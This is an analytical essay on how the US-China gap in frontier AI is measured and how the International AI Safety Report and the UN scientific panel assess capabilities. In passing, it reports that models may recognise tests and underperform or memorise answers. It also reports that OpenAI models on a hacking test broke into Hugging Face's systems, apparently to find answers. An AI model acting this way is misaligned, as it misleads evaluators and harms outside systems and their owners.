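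Estimates of a 3 per cent gap and a nine-month gap can both be correct. Bloomberg's 3 per cent figure came from the LiveBench benchmark, on which the best DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. A percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's tests, V4 scored 97 per cent on a mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100, so near the maximum that little difference could show. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study of 447 models, put the gap between 1.4 and 6.8 per cent, depending on the metric.

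Chinese evaluators have mostly measured how dangerous models are. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a risk-monitoring platform that gives the same tests to models from American, Chinese and European companies. It combines how much a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, with how reliably the model refuses. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory's related *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that no model it tested had crossed the laboratory's red lines. These projects matter for a common assessment because Chinese experts already test both countries' models on the same scale, but they don't produce a lag in months to compare with CAISI's.

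CAISI's work would be an awkward starting point for a shared account. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, the models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI. That comparison may interest American buyers, but officials in Beijing are unlikely to see the institute that made it as a neutral judge of capability.

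American officials can also judge China's best released AI models better than Chinese officials can judge America's, though neither side can test the other country's unreleased models. CAISI downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on servers it controls, for as long as it likes. A Chinese institute that wants to test GPT-5.5 has to use the public version, with its safeguards on, if it can get access at all.

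### Is China trying to win the same race?

Washington would worry less about an eight-month lag if China were not trying to close it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that American talk of a race to superintelligence misstates China's aims. He found little evidence that China's leaders were in such a race, and warned that Americans could start one by believing it already existed.

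Several people who have dealt with Beijing agree with much of this. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, or less convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a human can, was near and would transform everything. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that Beijing sees several races and cares most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading Chinese companies on the stock market were worth about $20 billion.

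Remler, who took part in the first official US-China talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, doubted that China's position was a strategy. The heads of top Chinese laboratories had complained for months that they were short of computing power for frontier work, and some had said they might never catch up. They would have had little reason to complain if they did not want to reach the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025.

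The financial argument has also weakened. CAISI noted that Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. Z.ai is still worth far less than OpenAI, but a company whose value has risen ninefold in half a year can raise money for a much larger training run.

Both accounts can be right if one describes the state and the other describes the companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger for Beijing's policy than for the companies. Officials have put computing power into specific applications, while several of the companies want what OpenAI wants. In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale by training their own models on the American models' answers, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. The state's view may also have changed since 2025. Sullivan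 thought the Chinese leadership felt more urgency by the time of the Mythos alarm.

Some talk of an AI race is tactical. Edelman, a guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said that people in both countries use the idea to advance their own aims. He said this happens more in the United States, while in China the idea is more "baked into the dynamic". The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin went further in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, and dismissed the belief that China would keep racing if America slowed down, though nobody has tested whether it would.

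Better numbers may not change many minds in Washington. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests have consistently shown China behind, yet Americans keep describing it as catching up or about to win. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Some wondered whether the benchmarks missed a secret advantage. Qian thinks Americans often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

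If Qian is right, an assessment that reported only test scores would leave out most of what worries people. A more useful assessment would examine popular claims one at a time, such as the belief that abundant electricity or a large number of engineers will soon put China ahead, and explain how each advantage could and could not help develop the most advanced models.

### Time horizons and other fragile measurements

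Even a government that wanted to rely on quantitative measures would have trouble choosing among them. Many forecasts now use a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, an American research organisation, developed the best-known version. METR records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. A curve fitted to the results gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one-half.

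Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. If its 50 per cent horizon is *h* hours, its odds on a task of *t* hours are *h*/*t*. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, which is an 80 per cent chance of success. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore one hour. Two analysts can quote "the time horizon" of this model and differ by a factor of four because they chose different success rates.

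The method works well while models fail a fair share of the tasks, but once they can do nearly all of them, small differences in results can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take people 16 hours, and there are only 15 of these. A model that solves 12 of them has odds of 4 to 1 at that length, which under the same rule implies a horizon of 64 hours. If it solves 10, its odds are 2 to 1 and the implied horizon is 32 hours. Solving two fewer tasks halves the estimate, and both estimates are much longer than any task in the test.

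In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it was measured. If horizons were doubling every four months, that range would equal about a year and a half of progress, more than twice most estimates of the gap between the United States and China. An assessor who measured an American model one way and a Chinese model another could easily put the wrong country ahead.

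The software around a model can matter almost as much as the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the information available to the model. The lower score is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same set-up. The higher score may be a better guide to what OpenAI can do with Astra, which a worried rival would want to know.

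Smaller details of testing also affect scores. To its credit, CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, a few lines telling the model how to lay out its answers. It found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without the prompt, so a careless or hostile tester could make a rival's model look weaker by leaving it out.

Test scores can also mislead if a model has already seen the answers. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include the questions and solutions of public tests, so CAISI keeps PortBench private. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, where they scored 74 and 81 per cent, and by 34 points on PortBench. The wider gap could mean that DeepSeek trained on the public test, but OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini had nearly the same pair of scores as V4, with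 73 per cent on the public test and 41 on the private one. PortBench may instead be harder, or better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

Other comparisons of public and private tests also suggest that public tests make trailing models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. It also suggests that private tests might exaggerate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

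American and Chinese developers both tend to report higher scores for their models than independent testers do. SPAR compared 194 pairs of developer and independent scores and found that the developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average. The size of this gap did not differ by a statistically significant amount between American and Chinese companies. An American official who discounts Chinese claims but accepts American ones will tend to overestimate the American lead.

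It is harder to correct for the problem Bengio and colleagues raised, of models that recognise a test and do worse on it. Testers can keep questions secret or agree on a prompt, but they have no equally simple way to find out how much better a model could have done. An official who is already suspicious can cite this uncertainty to dismiss any reassuring score.

### Can different testers get the same result?

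To base a common assessment on tests, American and Chinese experts need some reason to think they would get the same results. The closest thing to a trial so far came in July 2026, when AISI and CAISI together examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes warned that their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 was much less certain than those for other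 models, because it came from ExploitBench alone.

The joint test also allows a small check on repeatability. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24 per cent in the joint assessment two weeks later. A change in the set-up may explain the gap. The gap is too small to affect the ranking, since Mythos Preview had scored 57 per cent, but it would matter if two models had similar scores.

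AISI and CAISI also broadly agreed about GLM-5.2 when they tested it separately. Both found its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, although AISI placed it further behind on longer attacks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between American and Chinese testers would be, because two friendly institutes that exchange methods might be expected to agree.

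CAISI's checks on the Chinese companies' own figures are more encouraging. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and reproduced the scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai had reported. It also reproduced Z.ai's result on a mathematics test. The US government and the companies got the same results on the same tests, so the disagreement about how far behind these models were came mostly from the choice of tests, which experts from two rival countries could negotiate.

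A wider group of testing institutes, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has run joint exercises since November 2024. The report on its third exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, focuses on how to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The participants felt that the methods were still too new for particular models' scores to be the main point. They came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. China does not belong to the network and did not take part, and the United States was not listed as a participant in that exercise either.

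Chinese testers took no part in the assessment of Kimi K3, although the Chinese company Moonshot made the model. Including them would have revealed few secrets, since Moonshot was about to publish the weights. Including them in a similar assessment of Mythos Preview would mean giving them a version of an American model with its safeguards switched off, which neither Anthropic nor the US government is likely to allow.

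## How are the two existing international reports made, and what do they say about capabilities?

Chinese testers did not take part in the joint test of Kimi K3, but scientists from both China and the United States have contributed to two written assessments. The *International AI Safety Report* is older and more technical. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers more subjects and was written by a panel that the General Assembly created. Both reports synthesize existing research, and neither was designed to measure the gap between the two countries.

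### From Bletchley to the 2026 edition

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments attending wanted a shared account of the science, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris.

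The field was moving too fast for one report a year, so Bengio's team added two short Key Updates in the autumn of 2025. The October update covered capabilities, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published a month later, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

That edition is narrower than the first, which also discussed bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues left those subjects to others, including the UN panel, and concentrated on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio said the change followed long consultation and that careful analysis was most valuable where uncertainty was greatest. The narrower scope also made the report more useful to a government worried about a rival, since more of it now concerns the most capable systems.

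### Who writes the Safety Report, and who can change it

The 2026 edition lists 33 writers and a Chair, Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the text. Governments have no stated role in choosing the writers, but 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an Expert Advisory Panel. Australia's nominee was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* page.

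Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the advisory panel, a group of senior scientists, and companies and civil society organisations. The panel's members may give only technical feedback. The writers consider each comment and use it "where appropriate", so a government cannot block a sentence through its nominee. Governments can block sentences at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the main summary line by line. The writers are therefore protected from political pressure, but no government has agreed to any particular finding.

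When experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues describe the competing views and cite the research behind each. One table lists what "most experts agree" current systems can and cannot do. They sometimes quantify disagreements. When researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, the median answer was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among skilled generalist forecasters. Readers can trace such a dispute to published work, but they cannot tell whether the Chinese nominee accepted a finding.

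Nine of the report's 33 writers are at American universities, while only one works for a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI. The US government nonetheless declined to back the report. The Chinese government has a nominee who could comment on the draft, and two of the senior advisers are at Tsinghua University. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but none was Chinese.

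Britain's role, which is visible on the report's second page, could also give a Chinese official who wanted to distrust the report a reason to do so. The British Crown owns the copyright, and nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat work for AISI, which tests Chinese models alongside the US government. Still, Bengio and colleagues stress that the writers had full discretion over the content, and the text doesn't read like British government policy.

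### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as improving quickly but "jagged", meaning that a system may do well at a hard task and fail at an easy one. In 2025 the best systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. But systems had trouble counting the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an agent halfway through a job.

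Bengio and colleagues relied heavily on METR's time horizons for the overall trend. In software work, agents could complete tasks that take a person about half an hour with an 80 per cent success rate, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At a 50 per cent success rate, they could complete tasks that take a person a little over two hours. The length of tasks agents could complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If that trend continued, agents would manage projects of several hours by 2027 or 2028 and of several days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues warned that an 80 per cent success rate is too low for many jobs, and that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, where people often lack information and have to coordinate with others.

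They expected the inputs to AI progress to keep growing. The computing power used in the largest training runs had risen about fivefold a year, and better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Chips and electricity could support this growth until about 2030. Funding was less certain, because a leading training run already cost around $500 million in computing, the next generation might cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, and investors might stop paying if they saw poor returns.

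The report presents four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD developed and treats all four as plausible. It finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Earlier technology with a similar path |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 |
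| Progress slows | Useful assistants that remember things and correct some mistakes, but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

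The wide range fairly represents what experts believe, but it gives rival governments little to agree on. An official who expects China to have superhuman AI by 2030 and a colleague who expects progress to stop can both cite the report in support.

Some of the numbers also need careful reading. The 2026 edition projects in one place that the computing power for the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold. If computing power grows fivefold a year, it reaches the smaller figure in three years and the larger in about five. An analyst could cite either figure, depending on whether the aim was to alarm a minister or reassure him.

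A mistake about DeepSeek bears more directly on misperception. Bengio and colleagues write that the costs of pre-training DeepSeek's V3, the first and most expensive stage of building the model, "were not reported". DeepSeek had put them at about $5.3 million in its technical report on V3, so a year later the synthesis was still wrong about a public fact behind the DeepSeek alarm. The mistake takes up only a few words in a very long report and changes none of its main conclusions. But it suggests that a synthesis meant to settle disputes between rivals would need specialists from both countries to check its claims about each.

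### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues built the 2026 edition around a problem they call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but solid evidence about its risks arrives slowly. If a government acts early, it may get stuck with a policy that doesn't work or does harm, but if it waits for proof, it may leave people exposed to dangers it could have reduced.

Evidence arrives slowly partly because the science is hard. Researchers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and a model that does well on tests before release may do badly with real users. But companies already have much of the evidence, and outsiders know especially little about systems that a company uses only internally. Outsiders also can't repeat the company's work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has been growing about 3.5-fold a year.

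Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. Bengio and colleagues point out that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed data. They note that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, that should bring out more evidence.

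The dilemma is worse between rivals. Officials who suspect a secret programme may not get proof until the other side uses the system, but acting on suspicion risks a needless race or attack. A report could help somewhat by providing good evidence sooner, but the Safety Report's writers know only what their published sources contain about secret programmes.

The reports come closest to discussing misperception when they cover competition between countries. They note that a government may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own companies, particularly if it perceives that other countries are not doing the same. They mention this as an obstacle to regulation, but do not set out to examine whether such perceptions are accurate or who might correct them.

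### A panel with a mandate from the General Assembly

Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the UN panel to an advisory body that spent almost a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that they needed a sounder factual basis. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that receives the panel's annual reports.

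The panel has 40 members, whose three-year terms run until February 2029. The Secretary-General proposed the members, and the General Assembly appointed them over American opposition. The resolution allows no more than two members of any one nationality, so the United States and China, which dominate the industry, have only two each. Russia has one member, though it has no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

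Members serve in a personal capacity. In its announcement of the report, the United Nations (2026) called them independent of any government, company or institution. Minkara notes that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Their independence therefore depends on the role they have agreed to play rather than on who pays them. In any country, a scientist whose laboratory depends on a ministry may hesitate to sign a finding that embarrasses the ministry.

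The preliminary report represents what the members call a "broad consensus", and none of them has to endorse every point. In the United Nations text, they affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The rule helped 40 people from very different countries finish a report in less than five months. It also weakens the report as a common assessment, because readers could not tell if a Chinese or American member had rejected a sentence about their own country's position. Those are the sentences that a rival would most want both sides to accept.

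The panel has kept strictly to non-military matters. Its report covers hacking but leaves out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse where it concerns armed forces. The report describes how a new model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The report could explain what this meant for hospitals and banks, but not what an army might do with it, which a rival's defence ministry would ask about first.

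### What the UN panel found

The United Nations report, published on 1 July 2026, describes progress that has not slowed and may be speeding up. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be very hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The best models answered about 95 per cent of GPQA-Diamond's science questions correctly, up from 36 per cent in 2023.

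The panel also reproduced two measures of the trend. Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. METR's time horizons had doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before that. The panel's members were cautious about such scores, partly because models can memorise answers and recognise when they are being tested.

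The panel reports an American lead in notable models as well as in computing power. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models (55 per cent), Chinese institutions produced 35 (33 per cent), and the rest of the world produced 13. The Safety Report gave shares for 2024 of 64.5 per cent for the United States and 24.2 per cent for China, so the American lead on this count shrank considerably in a year. But a model can count as notable simply because it cost more than $1 million to train or had over a million users, so a country could produce many notable models without producing any of the best.

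The panel's computing figures cover only the 500 largest *known* clusters of AI computers, so they would do little to reassure an official who believes that China has secretly built a large data centre.

The panel describes an information asymmetry between companies and society. The companies that build frontier models also design most of the methods for testing their safety, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel concluded that without independent tests like those required for medicines and aircraft, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It suggested that trusted evaluators would need deeper access to closed models to check for some kinds of dangerous behaviour.

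The panel's own report, for example, describes what Claude Mythos Preview can do by drawing on publications by Anthropic, which built the model, and on Mozilla's account of using it to find faults in the Firefox browser. These sources may well be accurate, but the panel had no independent test to compare with Anthropic's claims.

The panel plans a first comprehensive report for 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May. The panel can also publish briefs on single topics between annual reports. The topics it has mentioned include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of regulation, but not how countries compare in frontier AI. The preliminary report also does not estimate how many months separate Chinese and American models.

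### How quickly the findings age

Even a careful finding can go out of date quickly, as the Safety Report's half-hour figure did. It relied on evidence up to the end of November 2025. By 8 May 2026, METR's best 80 per cent time horizon was about six times as long, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, reported in June.

At one doubling every seven months, growth from 30 minutes to 186 would take a little over 18 months. Starting from the end of November 2025, agents would have reached 186 minutes around June 2027. They reached it in May 2026, about 13 months early. Even at the faster rate of one doubling every 4.6 months, they would not have reached it until about the end of 2026.

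Part of the jump may not be real progress. METR moved to a revised set of tasks in January 2026, so the two figures come from slightly different tests. The half-hour estimate was also approximate, since Bengio and colleagues put it at 20 to 30 minutes elsewhere in the report. The model behind it may also have come out some months before the cut-off. But three hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, so this estimate should be less affected by the problems that make the longest time horizons so uncertain. Most of the increase seems very likely to be genuine.

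An official still using the half-hour figure in May would have badly underestimated the best model. Officials in Washington could have avoided this error more easily than those in Beijing because they could ask CAISI. A slow report is therefore worst for the side with less access, which might also gain the most from a good one.

Forecasts became outdated just as quickly. The Safety Report cites a study in which experts gave even odds that AI would score at least 55 per cent on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and at least 75 per cent by 2030. The UN panel's figure of 88 per cent, published five months later, covers harder problems as well. Unless models did worse on the easier problems than on the harder ones, they had passed the score forecast for 2030 several years early.

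The two reports' treatment of loss of control also changed within the year. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers. In September, the UN panel presented the General Assembly with a report on loss of control. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio, now the panel's co-chair, on three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together in a real system that summer.

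The definition of loss of control had changed as well as the evidence. In February, it meant that an AI system was operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. By September, it meant that people could not reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. People eventually stopped the Hugging Face attack, so it fits the later definition better than the earlier one. Two governments using definitions from different reports could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether control had been lost.

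### How do the two compare?

The UN panel has a wider membership and a stronger formal mandate, but the Safety Report has more technical detail and explains its evidence more fully.

| | Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Authors | 33 writers under Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
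| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members through the General Assembly |
| How the authors settle the text | Writers have full discretion | Broad consensus of the members |
| American and Chinese authors | Nine writers at American universities, one at a Chinese organisation | Two members from each country |
| Latest evidence | November 2025 | Spring 2026 |
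| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Faster publications | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |

Both reports came out about two months after their newest evidence, so neither is clearly faster. That is quick for an international report but slow compared with the pace of new models. The panel's September report also came out about two months after the Hugging Face attack. A short update on a single event seems to be the fastest report either group can produce.

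The reports are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN report cites the Safety Report repeatedly, including on the evidence dilemma and the information asymmetry, and both use data from METR and Epoch AI. If METR had measured time horizons badly, both reports would repeat the error. The UN panel's agreement would also give a government that distrusted the Safety Report little reason to change its mind.

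The panel says it is needed because other assessments are limited in geography, subject or continuity, and because it is the only standing UN mechanism for regular scientific assessment of AI. Bengio says the narrower 2026 edition of his report was meant to leave broader social questions to bodies like the panel. This division works reasonably well for governments that want to learn about AI, but less well for rivals. The panel has two American and two Chinese members but covers the broader subject, while almost nobody from China helped write the detailed account of frontier capabilities.

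The UN panel could also be accused of giving political advice. It describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the Safety Report likewise makes no recommendations. Yet the panel writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN platform for talks between developers and governments is a promising option. When the United Nations released the panel's report, Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". She may be right, but a government that dislikes regulation could use remarks like these as an excuse to ignore the report's measurements.

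Bengio and colleagues accept the common complaint that existing reviews, including their own, are "static snapshots" of a fast-moving field, and they publish the Key Updates as a partial remedy. They have not resolved Pouget and colleagues' objection about confidential evidence, although they write more frankly in the 2026 edition about what companies keep to themselves.

The UN panel's September report shows how much these assessments depend on what companies disclose. One of the models used in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and the public knew about its role because OpenAI identified it. If the model had stayed inside OpenAI's laboratory, neither group of experts would have had anything about it to cite.

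## What would a panel modelled on the IPCC, or an AI observatory, add?

Governments helped to set up both existing reports, but none has agreed to any particular finding in either. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments must agree on every line of a report's summary. Since 2023 several groups have proposed a similar panel for AI, and another has proposed an observatory. With an agreed text, each rival would know what the other had accepted, and with an observatory, both could learn of changes sooner. Neither body could find out much about work that a laboratory wanted to keep secret.

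### How the IPCC agrees on a text

The IPCC is a panel of 195 governments that commissions scientists to assess published research and does no original research itself. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, each report starts with a meeting where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the scope, timetable and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau, the panel's elected leadership, selects them and tries to balance disciplines and regions.

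The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it. They then write a second draft and a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, which governments also comment on. At least two editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every comment, and the IPCC eventually publishes all the comments and replies. According to Ho and colleagues, the most recent assessment when they wrote had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Pouget and colleagues put the whole cycle at five to seven years.

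According to an IPCC factsheet (2024), governments approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line, in talks with the scientists who drafted it. They accept the full report as a whole, meaning that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated its wording.

Approval sessions can be contentious. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes one from the first assessment, in 1990. American delegates wanted the text to stress uncertainty, Soviet delegates wanted it to mention possible benefits to farming, and Brazil's delegates brought a new study to dispute what the scientists had written about deforestation. The meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates shouting at one another. IPCC authors attend these sessions and judge whether a proposed change fits the underlying report, so governments can't simply invent findings, but they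 can make a sentence vaguer or have it deleted.

The IPCC's March 2023 session shows both the time that negotiation takes and its effect on wording. The draft summary repeated text from recent IPCC reports, often word for word. Delegates still met from 13 to 19 March to agree on which findings were most important, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Finland tried to add that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not go in, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

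The benefit of government approval is that it makes the text hard for governments to disown. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that it makes states active participants in the assessment and gives them ownership of its contents. A minister who attacks a sentence in the summary has to explain why the ministry's own delegate agreed to it.

If both governments approved a summary, it could also show each rival which findings the other accepts, which American and Chinese officials cannot learn from either of the existing AI reports. In Schelling's account of surprise attack, each side needs to know what the other believes as well as what is true, and a text that both have approved is one of the few ways to show each other what they believe.

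### A government can approve a report and still ignore it

Approving an IPCC summary can commit a government to very little, as the report on 1.5°C of warming shows. The members of the UN climate treaty invited the IPCC to write the report, and IPCC governments approved its summary in October 2018. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait wanted the conference only to "note" the report and blocked wording that would "welcome" it. The conference instead welcomed the report's "timely completion". All four governments belong to the IPCC, and any of them could have held up the summary in October. The US State Department had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

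The report still helped make the 1.5°C goal a legitimate subject for research and negotiation, according to Hughes, who notes that few scientists had taken much interest in it before the Paris Agreement of 2015. An approved text can change what scientists and negotiators discuss, even if it does not lead a reluctant government to act differently.

The United States has since gone much further. A country can't formally leave the IPCC, but it can stop taking part. In March 2025 the US government missed a plenary meeting for the first time since the IPCC was founded in 1988, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026). It missed another in October, nominated no authors for the current assessment and paid nothing that year, after providing about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced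 that the country would withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other organisations. The administration called them "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026).

American governments took part in approving IPCC summaries for more than three decades, but that did not bind the next president. American scientists have taken part more consistently. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions working on the new assessment, some with travel funded by charities. The Safety Report also has American writers but no backing from the American government.

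The climate comparison may put some Americans off. After the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* attacked the idea and described the IPCC's reports as "supposedly authoritative". The US administration is also unlikely to find "an IPCC for AI" an attractive name, since it has withdrawn from the IPCC.

### Why the ozone panels had more effect

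The Scientific Assessment Panel on the ozone layer has had a more direct effect on policy than the IPCC, with less involvement from governments. Ho and colleagues list it as another possible model for AI. It works under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty obliges its members to review their controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels beforehand. Governments set the questions but do not negotiate the answers line by line. After the first assessments in 1989, members agreed to phase out the main chemicals, known as CFCs, by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

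Governments had already promised by treaty to make a decision once they had the ozone findings. AI has no such treaty, so the governments that receive the UN panel's reports have no limits to tighten.

Ozone scientists also had help from industry. Engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals sat on a separate technology panel and knew which substitutes were nearly ready. Anyone with the right instruments could also check a government's claims. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it, and scientists later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Other countries cannot detect an unreleased AI model this way, because it gives off nothing that drifts across borders.

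### The proposals for AI

Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI in July 2023. It would bring experts together to assess subjects such as dangerous capabilities and the effect of regulation on innovation. Because there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, the Commission would also run workshops and publish research agendas to encourage more. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that a commission with members from all over the world might never reach agreement, and that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with the technology better.

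In October 2023, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt argued for an AI panel in the Financial Times article *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). The panel would answer basic questions for politicians, such as which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. Like the IPCC, it would do no primary research and give no policy advice, which the article presented as a way to avoid conflicts of interest.

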